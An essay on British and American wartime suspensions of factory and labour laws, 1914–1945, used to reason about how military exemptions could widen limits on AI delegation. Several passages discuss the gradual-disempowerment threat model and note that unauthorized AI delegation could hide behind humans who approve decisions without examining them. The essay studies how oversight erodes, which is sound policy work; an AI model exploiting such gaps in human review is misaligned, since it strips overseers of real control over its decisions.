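# Wartime suspension of civilian regulation and what it implies for limits on AI delegation

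## What wartime suspension is and why it matters for limits on AI

A government suspends civilian regulation in wartime when it lifts peacetime rules, in whole or in part and for a limited time, because it finds that they hinder the war effort. British law allowed this before the First World War. The *Factory and Workshop Act, 1901* limited working hours for women and young people and set health and safety rules, but it also let the Home Secretary, in "any public emergency", exempt factories that belonged to the Crown or worked for it under a named contract. In June 1915, ten months into the war, a regulation in The London Gazette (1915) extended this power to any private factory, even one with no government contract, if the Home Secretary was satisfied that wartime conditions made the exemption necessary for "work which is required in the national interest".

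Lawmakers have begun to write rules that bar artificial intelligence from making some decisions. These rules often include a military exemption, which means they don't apply to armed forces, defence work or national security. A major war, or a crisis that governments treat like one, could widen this narrow exemption into a general one, or it could leave the rules largely in place. Britain's wartime factory record gives some support to both possibilities. By the summer of 1915 the Home Office had issued thousands of exemption orders, but in most cases they allowed protected workers no more than seven and a half hours of overtime a week, according to Hansard (1915), the official record of debates in Parliament.

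### What a limit on AI delegation is

A limit on AI delegation is a rule that requires a human to make or approve certain decisions, or that caps how much of a task people may hand to AI. California has one for health insurance. Insurers there may use AI to help review treatment requests, as the trade publisher Open Minds noted in *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. But under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, must make that decision after considering the patient's circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation.

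In a similar hypothetical case, the company that runs an electricity grid might let AI balance supply and demand from second to second, while a rule leaves any decision to shut down part of the grid to a human operator. Waiting for the operator's approval normally takes a minute or two. During a cyberattack that spreads in seconds, that delay could leave a city without power, and the company would have a serious argument for skipping the approval.

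Factory law restricted how long people could work, while limits on AI delegation require people to do certain work, but both become harder to keep when workers are scarce. The first ground for exemption in the 1915 regulation was the loss of men to the armed forces and to government service.

### Why people propose limits, and why states exempt their armies

The California law protects individual patients, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader argument for limits. It says that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, buying, striking or boycotting. The systems also need people, which matters more than it seems. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and listen to them, and human police officers can refuse an order.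 As AI takes over the work, institutions stop needing people and have less reason to serve them. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies comes to resemble an oil state, which can ignore its public. People as a whole could lose their influence over these institutions without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible.

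This scenario is a chain of plausible incentives with some historical parallels, but nobody has observed the whole chain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that several of them, including this one, assume uninterrupted AI progress. A major war would weaken that assumption, because it could speed up military AI while cutting off the chips, power and trade that civilian AI depends on.

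If the argument is right, limits on delegation are an obvious response. Kulveit and colleagues propose laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI autonomy in particular domains, but they expect these laws to serve mostly as stopgaps, perhaps as steps toward something more durable. The more value people forgo by following a rule, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and a country that keeps its limits may end up weaker than rivals that drop theirs.

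Fear of falling behind a rival also makes states insist on military exemptions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will prefer AI systems to human-controlled weapons because they are faster and potentially cheaper, and that a government which declines the better system "may appear irresponsible". The paper treats this as a danger because human oversight becomes impractical as operations grow more opaque and complex. These exemptions also apply where, according to Kulveit and colleagues, human participation has been a real check on the state, since soldiers can refuse orders.

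British policy in late 2026 both promotes military AI and seeks limits on AI. In October, Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, described military AI as a national priority and said the new government had committed further to its ambitions for AI. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact, has four guardrails, none of which mentions armed forces: control over what AI does, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

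### Exemption, suspension, non-enforcement and direction

It is easy to run together four arrangements that work quite differently.

A permanent exemption puts a body or a purpose outside a rule from the start, with no need for an emergency and no end date. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. By contrast, British factory law in 1901 applied expressly to the Crown's own factories, and the Home Secretary could release them from it only by special order in an emergency.

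A suspension lifts a rule temporarily without repealing it. Governments usually do this through an exemption order, an official permit that releases a named firm or class of firms from stated parts of the rule. Sir John Anderson, Home Secretary at the start of the Second World War, described a cautious use of such orders in Hansard (1939). He had authorised changes to working hours at large numbers of factories, always for limited periods and with regular reviews to see what he could cut back, but had not released any factory from the whole Act.

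Under non-enforcement, the rule stays in force but a firm that breaks it escapes the penalty. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes excusing a firm in advance from declining to act after a violation. In 1915 the Leeds munitions maker Greenwood and Batley kept women and young people at work for thirty hours straight, through Friday, Friday night and Saturday morning, and brought them in again on Sunday from six in the morning until five in the evening. No exemption covered this. The Home Office prosecuted, with the agreement of the War Office, and the magistrate dismissed the case. William Brace, the junior Home Office minister, told the Commons on 10 June that "we cannot help it if the magistrates make a mistake" (Hansard, 1915). The King in Council approved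 the wider exemption power the same day, so the ministry was loosening the law while also trying to enforce it.

A direction power lets a government tell private firms what to produce, for whom and in what order. Britain created a Minister of Munitions with such powers in 1915. An order to produce does not by itself exempt the firm from any rule. A government could require an AI company to serve the defence ministry before its other customers and still leave every human-approval rule in force. In practice, direction may lead to suspension, because a firm ordered to deliver more by a fixed date has a good reason to ask for an exemption.

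### From trigger to expiry

A wartime suspension can go through five steps: a trigger, widening, practice that changes before the law does, feedback from results, and then expiry or persistence. Any given case may stop early or skip a step.

The trigger is the event or declaration that makes the power usable. The 1901 Act required a public emergency but did not define one, so the Home Secretary had to judge whether one existed. Other laws require a security finding, which is an official's formal statement that an exemption is necessary for national security. The wording could matter a good deal for limits on AI, because a large cyberattack or an epidemic might satisfy a loosely drafted clause without any declaration of war.

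Widening, the extension of an exemption from military work to civilian work, is hard to measure. Britain enlarged its factory exemption by regulation again in 1939, and Anderson admitted in an answer printed in Hansard that it would often be difficult to tell how far his use of the new regulation went beyond what the older power already allowed. A country can also write the wider exemption into its ordinary law, so that covering civilian work in an emergency needs no further regulation. Saint Lucia's Labour Act, as published by the island's Attorney General's Chambers, for example, lets a minister in a public emergency exempt establishments that belong to the state or work for it, and also any "whose activities are vital to the national interest".

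Firms and officials can go beyond what the law allows by acting as if a suspension were broader than it is. By July 1915, enough people believed the Factory Acts had lapsed altogether that the Home Secretary put a notice in the newspapers. The notice, as Brace described it to the Commons (Hansard), explained that an employer needed an order, had to apply for it in advance, and could get relief only on specified matters. A factory inspector could count the hours worked, but unauthorized delegation to AI may be much harder to see, because a person can keep approving decisions long after they stop examining them, and the paperwork looks the same. Kulveit and colleagues, writing about peacetime, warn that companies may have strong economic reasons to delegate "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law".

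The results of suspending a limit then influence policy. Commenting on the thirty-hour shift in Leeds, Brace said such hours made the workers less efficient and harmed the national interest, so the Home Office could defend limits on hours as a way to increase munitions output as well as to protect the women workers. Delegation to AI may not produce similar evidence, because an AI system does not tire. If it performs well without human approval, its record becomes an argument for keeping the limit suspended, though a conspicuous failure would strengthen the case for restoring it.

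In the last step, the suspension either expires or persists. An expiry clause ends it on a set date or event unless someone renews it. A restoration pledge is a promise, sometimes written into law, to bring the suspended rules back after the emergency. Skeptics of these devices describe a ratchet, a claimed tendency of emergency measures to outlast the emergency. ACUS advises agencies to announce how long a waiver will last, and to consider revising a rule once they have approved many similar waivers of it. Revision makes sense when the rule is out of date, but it can also be a legitimate way for temporary waivers to become permanent law.

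The disempowerment argument depends nearly entirely on whether people can restore the suspended limits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that temporary delegation is not enough to disempower people permanently; they must also permanently lose any realistic means of taking their influence back. An expiry clause preserves the legal means but does less to preserve the practical one. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which looks ahead to government by systems at or above human level, argues that deeper delegation erodes the human capacity to contest it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. How fast this would happen is uncertain, and a suspension of a few months might do little harm. But while a factory can return to shorter hours by sending people home earlier,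 an insurer that has dismissed its reviewing doctors, or a grid company whose operators have not handled a shutdown in five years, may be unable to comply on the day a rule is restored.

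## Britain: from Crown factories to any work in the national interest

British factory law had contained an emergency clause for thirty-six years when the First World War began. Under the *1878 factory workshop act*, a Secretary of State could exempt a factory from the Act "in case of any public emergency", but only if the factory belonged to the Crown. Parliament first extended this power to private factories through ordinary legislation thirteen years before the war, when section 150 of the Factory and Workshop Act 1901 added those working under a named Crown contract.

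### What section 150 allowed

To grant an exemption under section 150, the Home Secretary had to issue an order setting its scope and duration. A private firm could get an exemption only for its government work. On a plain reading, a company that made army boots and ladies' shoes in the same factory could get an exemption for the boots but not for the shoes.

Within those bounds the Home Secretary had full discretion. The section set no maximum period for an exemption and did not require him to show that one was necessary. It applied to every part of the Act, so an order could have lifted the rules on fencing machinery as well as the limits on hours.

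In practice firms mostly wanted longer hours. *Economic Effects of the World War upon Women and Children* (Andrews and Hobbs, 1921) gives the normal legal week for women as 55 hours in textile factories and 60 in other factories, where the law also allowed some overtime. Adult men had no such limit. According to Hansard (1915), an MP asked on 28 April about a craftsman at the government's small arms factory in Enfield who had died of exhaustion, reportedly after working eighty and a half hours a week since August. Cecil Harmsworth, then the junior Home Office minister, replied that his department had no power over men's hours. The exemption orders therefore record only part of the overwork, because a firm needed no permission to work a man eighty hours a week.

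### The words that widened the power

Regulation 6A, which the King in Council made on 10 June 1915 under the Defence of the Realm Acts, enlarged the power in section 150 without amending the section. The text in The London Gazette (1915) extends the Home Secretary's power to "any factory or workshop", so a link to the Crown was no longer required. The test was instead whether the work was "required in the national interest", a phrase that is not limited to weapons or other goods for the armed forces.

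The grounds for an exemption were almost as broad. A firm that had lost no men could still rely on "other circumstances arising out of the present war", which by the middle of 1915 could describe nearly any difficulty in British industry. Whether the exemption was necessary was a matter of the Home Secretary's own opinion, since he had only to be "satisfied" that it was.

Some of the wording limited the power. "Necessary" is stricter than "useful", and section 150 had not required necessity at all. The Home Secretary still had to issue an order with a stated extent and period. Because the regulation referred to "the present war", no later government could reuse it for a different emergency.

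The Home Office did use its powers outside the arms industry. Adelaide Anderson, who led the women's branch of the factory inspectorate throughout the war, writes in *Women in the Factory* that emergency orders relaxed hours in both munitions and non-munitions industries. Andrews and Hobbs report that by 1917 orders allowed women to work at night in flour mills, oil and cake mills, and maltings. The munitions category also grew during the war. Anderson observes that industries such as soap, rubber, paper and cement became "munitions" in the technical sense because they supplied more and more war material.

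Anyone drafting a military exemption from a limit on AI delegation has to choose between the same two tests. An exemption based on who the customer is, as in section 150, grows only as the state buys more, although the state may buy a great deal in a long war. An exemption based on how important the work is can cover a hospital or a power company as soon as an official decides the country needs it.

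### Thousands of orders

Manufacturers of army supplies asked for longer hours in the first weeks of the war, before labour became scarce. In September 1914 more than 40 per cent of women workers were unemployed or on short time, and the factory inspectors wondered whether it was right to let some women work excessive hours while others had no work. The manufacturers asked because their orders were urgent. The German army was advancing on Paris, and the British force in France needed equipment ranging "from big guns to boot nails", a phrase Andrews and Hobbs quote.

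The first exemption orders went to individual firms and lasted one month each. They usually let the firm either run eight- or twelve-hour shifts at any time of day or add two hours of overtime on five days a week. The Home Office rarely allowed overtime on Saturdays or any work on Sundays, and it required extra meal breaks. It then drew up standard terms for whole trades, largely after conferences with employers and workers, though each firm still had to apply.

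Between 4 August 1914 and 19 February 1915 the Home Office issued 3,141 overtime permits of all kinds. The early ones lasted only a month, so a firm that kept renewing would be counted several times, and the number of firms was probably much lower. Night work was still unusual, with only 54 permits for it in force at the end of 1914. By July 1915 William Brace, Harmsworth's successor, put the number of orders at "many thousands" in Hansard (1915).

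In September 1915 the Home Office added a general order for non-textile factories that were legally eligible for an exemption and not already covered by the orders for some twenty-seven war trades. It allowed seven and a half hours of overtime a week and working days of up to fourteen hours. The figures in this table come from Andrews and Hobbs.

| Rule or practice | Weekly hours for women |
|---|---|
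| Normal limit, textile factories | 55 |
| Normal limit, other factories | 60, plus limited overtime |
| First one-month overtime orders, 1914 | 70 |
| Standard terms by trade, textile factories | about 65 |
| Standard terms by trade, other factories | 65 to 70 |
| General order, September 1915 | 67½ |
| Special cases in munitions, 1915 | 70 to 80 |
| What many women worked in 1915, by munitions officials' later admission | nearly 100 |

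The hours in the last row are much longer than any in the orders. Officials of the Ministry of Munitions admitted to them on a visit to the United States in the autumn of 1917, and said the long weeks had continued for four to six months after the shortage of munitions came to light in the spring of 1915. The House of Commons also heard of a factory where girls regularly worked ten and a half hours a day, seven days a week, and had "many times" worked 95 hours in a week.

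Ministers gave a more reassuring account at the time. On 22 June, the Home Office said it had no reason to think that other munitions employers had worked their staff as hard as one notorious firm in Leeds (Hansard, 1915). On 23 September, Brace said that "in no case has permission been given to work excessive hours" (Hansard, 1915). His statement concerned only what the Home Office had permitted, so it could be true even if hundred-hour weeks were common. The June statement is harder to reconcile with what the munitions officials later said. An agent of the US Federal Trade Commission, quoted by Andrews and Hobbs, found that firms were continually exceeding the hours in the general order and that the Home Office struggled to stop them without the Ministry's support.

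Anderson thought that women's hours rarely reached the extremes common among men, apart from "special aberrations" that successful prosecutions helped to check. She was well placed to know what inspectors had found, but she also writes that women seldom complained about hours in 1914 and 1915, when hours were longest. An inspectorate that depended partly on complaints would have missed a good deal. The munitions officials had no obvious reason to exaggerate something so embarrassing. Very long weeks were probably widespread in munitions for part of 1915, and many were worked without legal authority.

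### The Leeds prosecutions

The notorious firm was Greenwood and Batley, the cartridge maker whose thirty-hour shift led to a failed prosecution. One of its workers, a girl under eighteen, started at six on a Friday morning and had an accident at seven on Saturday, after twenty-five hours at work. The accident alerted the factory inspectors. An older woman who started at the same time worked until eleven, according to the MP who raised the case in April, though Brace later put the end of the shift at midday. Andrews and Hobbs add that the firm already held an exemption permitting moderate overtime, which the shift far exceeded.

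At the first hearing the magistrate reportedly declined to convict for fear of limiting ammunition output. The Home Secretary had the case brought a second time. The firm's barrister called the prosecution "a piece of fatuous folly", said this was no time to talk about factory acts, and suggested the Home Office should have struck a medal for the girls. The magistrate then dismissed the summons under the Probation Act, which allowed a court to leave a firm unpunished even if the firm admitted the offence.

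John Butcher, the member for York, also defended the firm in the Commons on 10 June, saying that the overtime had been trifling and that without it a breakdown in one department would have stopped the rest of the works. Brace answered, as Hansard records, that Butcher had been "very seriously misinformed".

A second Leeds case ended the same way. The Kirkby Bank Screw Company pleaded guilty to five breaches of the Factory Act for working thirteen-year-old girls overtime without an order. The inspector told the court that both the War Office and the Ministry of Munitions considered overtime by girls that young unnecessary. But the firm had a letter supporting it, apparently from a War Office official, and the magistrate reproved the inspector and dismissed the charges. Herbert Samuel, by then Home Secretary, confirmed these facts on 22 February in Hansard (1916) and said he could take no further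 action.

Two dismissals in one city are weak evidence of how courts behaved elsewhere, but they do show a magistrate giving firms a kind of relief that the law reserved to the Home Secretary. The terms were also worse for the girls, because an exemption order would have capped their hours and required meal breaks, while a dismissal imposed no conditions.

### The belief that the Acts had lapsed

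The barrister's remark about the Factory Acts reflected a common view. Andrews and Hobbs report that as early as September 1914 the belief spread that the Acts were completely suspended until the end of the war. Some employers worked overtime without applying for an order, or continued after one had expired. By the summer of 1915 an MP was telling the Home Office that magistrates believed this too. The department's notice to the newspapers appeared on 5 July 1915, about ten months after the belief began to spread. Inspectors noted in 1916 that the belief was disappearing.

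The Factory Acts still applied in full to any factory without an order, and a factory that had one still had to obey every provision the order did not mention. Short accounts of the war that say Britain simply "suspended" the Acts repeat the mistake the Home Office was trying to correct, though the distinction may have meant very little to a woman in a shell factory in the summer of 1915. Even in July 1917 a women's labour leader said that "the factory act was in ruins". Andrews and Hobbs thought this too gloomy for the later part of the war, and the official figures support them, since a stricter order had by then brought most munitions work back to about sixty hours a week.

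### The second attempt, in 1939

When war came again, the emergency clause was in the Factories Act 1937, also as section 150. It covered the Crown's factories, building work for the Crown and any factory doing work on the Crown's behalf. This permanent clause was slightly wider than the 1901 version because an order no longer had to specify the contract. Defence Regulation 59 then widened it further. The regulation was made under the *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939*, whose purposes included "maintaining supplies and services essential to the life of the community", so civilian needs were covered alongside military ones from the start. Britain had taken ten months to widen the factory exemption in the first war, but the wider power was in use within three months in the second.

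The Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, used the new regulation sparingly at first. On 21 November he said that he had released no factory from the whole Act and did not intend to grant exemptions from most of its provisions (Hansard, 1939). He had made most of his changes to working hours under section 150 rather than the new regulation. Factory inspectors were consulting local union representatives about particular cases or types of case.

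Anderson explained his method in a longer statement on 7 December, also in Hansard (1939). By 2 December his orders covered about 1,400 factories. He had decided against general orders like those Britain adopted as the First World War went on, because nobody yet knew what standard hours would suit the new conditions. Inspectors sent him a detailed report on each factory, and his later orders often cut the hours that earlier ones had allowed.

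This was slow, and Anderson admitted to a shortcut. While a firm waited for his decision, an inspector could tell it that he "will not object to certain changes in hours". Ellis Smith, an MP who pursued the subject for weeks, complained that inspectors were in effect making the orders. Anderson denied this, and he had a good legal case because the arrangement still needed his formal order. But the firm could start the new hours before he had looked at the report. Smith also objected that Parliament had not seen the orders. Anderson replied that the Act required ministers to lay regulations, but not orders, before Parliament. MPs could therefore question him about an exemption but had no procedure for annulling it.

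The old misunderstanding had also returned. Smith said workers' representatives were hearing that the Factories Act no longer applied now that Regulation 59 was in force. Anderson called this a "misapprehension" and corrected it about three months into the war. Like Brace in 1915, he argued that conditions harmful to workers were harmful to production.

Factory-by-factory control did not last. In June 1940 a minister told the Commons that the special circumstances of the previous few weeks had led to relaxations for women and young people in a considerable number of cases (Hansard, 1940). By 20 November, a general order for engineering and other trades covered the great majority of departures from normal hours, according to the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin (Hansard, 1940). In both wars, the government began with individual permits and moved to general orders after roughly a year. Officials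 may be sincere when they promise to examine every exemption separately, but the work of doing so grows with the emergency.

### Which safety rules held

Ministers in both wars described the exemptions almost entirely in terms of hours. Brace said in June 1915 that orders had relaxed rules on "hours and other matters", but did not explain the other matters. Neither he nor Sir John Anderson reported any order that let a firm remove the guards from its machines. In the first war, some orders added protections that were not in the Factory Acts. Adelaide Anderson writes that the most important was a duty to provide the means of preparing and eating meals at the works, followed by supervision by competent women. In 1940, inspectors considering requests for longer hours had to take account of the workers' safety and health.

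Hours and safety were never fully separate, though. The rules on machinery were still in force, but they did little to protect the girl in Leeds, who had her accident in the twenty-fifth hour of her shift.

The government did relax one true safety rule, though the evidence comes from long after the war. On 10 November 1958, it listed what it was still doing under Regulation 59 (Hansard, 1958). It had allowed the owners of 170 steam boilers to go eighteen months between inspections, instead of the normal maximum of fourteen. A boiler that fails under pressure can kill people, so the change affected safety, but inspections continued at longer intervals.

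Most of the exemptions in that answer concerned women and young people. Firms held 1,665 exemptions under a 1950 order on evening work, and another 767 orders applied to particular factories. A 1947 order relaxed the rules on the length of working spells in cotton mills. It applied automatically, so the government did not know how many mills used it. Ministers had thus used a wartime regulation to create new peacetime exemptions for ordinary civilian industry. Since 1954 they had been able to use the regulation only for the employment of women and young people and for boiler inspections.

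Parliament kept Regulation 59 in force until at least December 1959. The *Factories Act 1961* repeated the 1937 emergency clause almost word for word. In a public emergency, Section 173 let a minister exempt the Crown's own factories, its building work, and private factories' work for the Crown. The section did not mention the national interest, so a government that wanted to exempt purely civilian work in a new emergency would have needed a new legal power.

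## The United States: the eight-hour law and state dispensations

American manufacturers had no single official, like Britain's Home Secretary, who could exempt them from limits on working hours. The federal eight-hour law covered work for the government, while state laws set the hours of women and young people in ordinary factories. In either world war, a firm might need an exemption from the federal government, its own state, or both.

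### The clause of March 1917

The Naval Appropriation Act of 4 March 1917 allowed the President, "in case of national emergency", to suspend the laws against working more than eight hours a day on contracts with the United States. In return, contractors had to pay at least time and a half for every hour beyond the eighth. David Ziskind, a Labor Department lawyer, writes in *The Impact of the War upon Labor Law* that the eight-hour law made no allowance for overtime on normal public works, so until the 1917 act contractors could not extend the working day even by paying higher wages.

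Like the British power of 1901, the clause depended on who the customer was. But the American clause covered contracts with any part of the federal government, including departments that had nothing to do with defence. Congress did not define a national emergency, require the President to find that a suspension was necessary, or set an end date for the power.

The main safeguard was overtime pay at time and a half after eight hours, so a contractor owed eleven hours' pay for a ten-hour day and fourteen for a twelve-hour day. British exemption orders usually capped the overtime a firm could use, whereas the American clause had no cap and relied on the extra cost to discourage long days. That cost would have done little to restrain a contractor who could pass it on to the government, but it did give workers something in return for the protection they lost. If a limit on AI delegation were suspended,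 a company that no longer had to get human approval for each decision might similarly have to pay outside reviewers to check a sample of decisions afterwards.

### Wilson's orders

President Woodrow Wilson began using the clause before the country was at war. The economist Gordon Watkins, in *Labor Problems and Labor Administration in the United States*, dates an order on Navy contracts to 22 March, although the Secretary of the Navy did not issue the waiver until June. On 3 April, three days before the declaration of war, Wilson suspended the limit for thirty days so that the Department of Agriculture could distribute seeds faster. Wilson's *Executive Order 2572* (1917) refers only to "present emergency conditions", with no argument that a good harvest would help the country fight.

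The next order, *Executive Order 2605* (1917), was much broader. On 28 April, Wilson suspended the limit for War Department contracts to construct any military building, and for any public work, such as a road or harbour, that the Secretary of War judged important for national defence. He also declared the state of war an "extraordinary emergency" under a separate eight-hour act of 1913. The declaration allowed longer days for the government's own employees as well as its contractors' if the Secretary considered the work necessary.

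On 20 September, Wilson's *Executive Order 2705* (1917) added construction for the Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory. It covered an emergency laboratory for standardising Army and Navy equipment, along with other buildings for research connected with the emergency. Unlike the seed order, neither this order nor the April one had a fixed end date. The April order ran until the emergency ended or Wilson changed it, and the September order applied "during the present national emergency".

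All these orders applied only to the government's own work. They did not exempt private factories that made goods for civilians, but the eight-hour law had never covered those factories.

The clause outlasted the war. Ziskind lists thirteen orders that President Franklin Roosevelt issued under it between 31 December 1940 and 14 January 1942, eleven of them before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Most concerned the construction of naval bases on islands. In September 1940 Congress also passed a standing rule that allowed workdays longer than eight hours if workers were paid time and a half, so contractors could lengthen the day without waiting for a presidential order.

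The extra pay proved harder to remove than the eight-hour limit. In February 1942 a bill in Congress proposed to repeal the overtime provisions of seventeen federal laws. Testifying on a similar bill, war agency officials said that most war plants already averaged a 48-hour week and that the production schedule did not require ending overtime pay. Union contracts generally required overtime pay anyway. Ziskind reports that the repeal effort failed decisively, largely because the war production agencies did not support it.

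Congress was more willing to relax some safety laws. In March 1942 it authorised the agencies that enforced navigation and ship inspection laws to waive them at the request of the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy. But in 1941 it had created a new system of inspections for coal mines.

### Which states gave way in 1917

Several states passed suspension laws within a month of the declaration of war. On 12 April 1917 Vermont let its Commissioner of Labor, with the Governor's approval, suspend the limits on women's and children's hours. New Hampshire followed on 19 April with a law that let the Governor suspend labour laws if the Council of National Defense, a federal body, requested the suspension. Connecticut passed a similar law on 2 May. Watkins adds that many other states threatened or broke down their protections, but he names only these three.

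When Governor Martin Brumbaugh of Pennsylvania asked Wilson about relaxing state labour laws, Wilson replied that it would be "most unfortunate", unfair to workers and likely to slacken the nation's energy. He also vetoed a bill for a nine-hour day for government employees. In November the Army's Chief of Ordnance issued General Orders No. 13, which set a maximum basic day of ten hours and called for one day of rest in seven and no child labour. The War Labor Policies Board later voted to require full compliance with state labour laws in the contracts of all federal departments.

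Wilson had himself suspended a limit on hours several times. The two positions are easier to reconcile given who was affected. The federal suspensions applied to "laborers and mechanics", many of them on building work, and guaranteed extra pay. The state laws mainly protected women and children, and a state could suspend them without giving the workers anything in return. Still, a governor who wanted to suspend his state's laws could have cited the President's example.

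Massachusetts set up a suspension committee with the help of the unions. Beyer's *History of Labor Legislation for Women in Three States* (1932), a study for the federal Women's Bureau, reports that labour leaders feared "wholesale nullification" of the laws if they conceded nothing. They negotiated a committee of the state labour commissioner, two employers' representatives and two workers' representatives. It held hearings on applications for suspension and could suspend any labour law that interfered with work the war emergency required.

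In its first year the committee received 145 applications and granted 65. Most of these permits let women work overtime, and a few allowed night work. As federal officials publicly backed peacetime standards, the committee granted fewer permits. Most supporters of the labour laws thought the state should never have created the committee, but they agreed that it had done little damage. Their judgement carries some weight because they had good reason to criticise the committee.

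### New York's refusal

New York came close to a much wider suspension. Soon after the declaration of war, Senator Elon Brown introduced a bill to let the state's industrial commission suspend all labour laws, under certain conditions, for the length of the war. Seventeen organisations held a protest meeting in New York City on 2 May 1917 and argued that the bill ignored what had happened in England and France. Both houses still passed it by overwhelming majorities.

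According to Beyer, some legislators thought the bill unwise but feared being called unpatriotic if they opposed it. Beyer's source is the correspondence of the Consumers' League, which led the opposition and may have been inclined to think that legislators privately agreed with it. The margin of the vote is at least consistent with Beyer's claim.

Governor Charles Whitman then held a public hearing. Three of the state's five industrial commissioners backed the bill and said they could use it without injuring the existing laws, while the other two opposed it. Manufacturers, employing printers and two chambers of commerce also supported it. Nearly every civic and welfare group concerned with working women and children sent someone to object. Whitman vetoed the bill on 2 June. He wrote that the state should learn from other nations' mistakes in suspending their labour laws, and that workers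 must not come to feel that the war's burdens fell hardest on those least able to bear them.

Whitman's veto left open the possibility of a later suspension. He said he was confident that no emergency would justify one "at least before the next session" of the legislature. Brown reintroduced the bill in 1918, and it failed after another campaign against it.

New York even tightened its law during the war. In 1917 it limited women in city restaurants to nine hours a day and 54 hours a week, after the Consumers' League interviewed about a thousand of them and found that half worked twelve hours a day, seven days a week. In 1918 it set the same weekly limit for women who delivered messages and banned girls under 21 from the job. Women were replacing men as messengers, and reformers argued that workers who had entered such jobs as a war service deserved protection.

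Britain's experience probably helped the opponents a good deal. By the spring of 1917 they could describe nearly three years of long hours there, whereas the Home Office had no recent example to learn from when it began issuing exemption orders in 1914. The opponents also had several weeks to persuade a governor with a veto.

### New York's dispensations, 1941 to 1945

In 1941, during the Second World War, Governor Herbert Lehman of New York gave the state's Industrial Commissioner power to grant dispensations, the state's term for exemption orders. According to the New York State Archives' *War Emergency Dispensation Committee*, manufacturers had to apply individually, and the Commissioner could then suspend restrictions on longer hours, night shifts or seven-day weeks for six months.

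The legislature approved this procedure in January 1942 and retroactively validated every decision the Commissioner had made. The retroactive validation suggests some doubt about whether the governor's permission had been enough. By then, a refusal would have been awkward, because the country had just entered the war and factories were already running on the new schedules.

In 1943 the legislature extended the law to all essential civilian industries. *State Labor Laws for Women with Wartime Modifications* (Sullivan and Buchanan, 1945), a Women's Bureau survey of state laws as of 15 December 1944, reports that the Commissioner could still grant a dispensation only if he considered it necessary to speed up war production, and that he had to take the workers' health and welfare into account. The survey describes the eligible employers as those engaged in "war work", although civilian industries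 had been eligible for more than a year. The term had apparently widened to include them, much as "munitions" came to include soap and cement in Britain.

In about two years, New York widened its exemption from manufacturers to essential industries generally, a change that required an act of the legislature rather than a regulation. Each employer in an eligible industry still needed a permit, which expired after six months as before.

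New York ended the dispensations soon after the fighting stopped. Those for minors ended on 1 September 1945, the day before Japan's formal surrender, and all the others on 31 October. The New York State Archives reports that none of the changes became permanent, which makes the state a clear counterexample to the idea of a ratchet. The legislature had kept the peacetime limits in law throughout, so it did not have to pass them again when the dispensations ended.

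### Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds

A later amendment let New York relax its labour laws for workers aged sixteen and seventeen. The state handled these cases more strictly than those of adults. They went to a special committee of the state War Council, with two labour leaders, two industrialists and a legislator as chair. The committee would grant a dispensation only after the business had been inspected.

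The committee's guidelines allowed a minor to work at most ten hours a day and fifty hours a week. They prohibited a seven-day week and work past midnight, and required a thirty-minute lunch break. These limits were tight by the standards of 1915, when the British Home Office was allowing women to work 67½ hours a week, but looser than one might expect from an official policy of protecting the young. Voyta Wrabetz, the president of an association of state and Canadian labour officials, said in October 1943 that the states were holding women to eight hours a day and 48 a week.

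Wrabetz's speech appears in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Laws and Their Administration, 1943* (1944). He told the association that factories were hiring more and more sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, and that the best way to protect them was to issue permits for work that was not too hazardous. Most workers in that season's canneries were women and children, and a big crop or bad weather sometimes meant very long days. He wanted young people to work such days only if a doctor had found them able to.

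Young workers also lost schooling. Wrabetz said that the states could not require full-time attendance, and under the circumstances should not. He hoped that employers and schools would arrange hours so that young workers could continue some schooling without an unhealthy combined load. Lost schooling was harder to reverse than a suspended hour limit, which can be restored on a fixed date, because a seventeen-year-old who left school in 1943 was nineteen when New York's dispensations ended.

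Two other states relaxed their age limits for female messengers. Ohio cut the minimum age from 21 to 18. New Mexico, which had banned girls under 21 from the work, let local school superintendents issue certificates to individual girls if the war effort required it, until six months after the war.

### Eight states, eight different arrangements

Sullivan and Buchanan's December 1944 survey shows that states differed in how they relaxed their labor rules during the war. Its section on weight lifting, barred occupations and similar conditions lists wartime relaxations, or powers to relax the rules, in eight states. Thirty-two of the 48 states had at least one such rule, so most of those 32 recorded no wartime change. The survey covers hour laws separately, so the eight are not a count of states that lengthened the working day. The details in this table come from the survey.

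| State | Rule affected | How the state relaxed it |
|---|---|---|
| California | 25-pound limit on lifting | Permit from the governor after an inspection |
| Massachusetts | Any rule on employing women or minors | Suspension by the labour commissioner, case by case |
| New Mexico | Ban on girls under 21 as messengers | Certificate from a school superintendent |
| New York | Restrictions on women's work | Dispensation from the commissioner |
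| Ohio | 25-pound limit on lifting; 20 barred occupations | Statute for all employers: 35 pounds, six barred occupations |
| Oregon | 25-pound limit on lifting | Commissioner rescinded the whole order |
| Pennsylvania | Bans on some work with lead, cranes, welding, boilers, railways and meters | Permission from the labour department, with conditions |
| Utah | Ban on work at mines and smelters | Statute for all employers, except for underground work |

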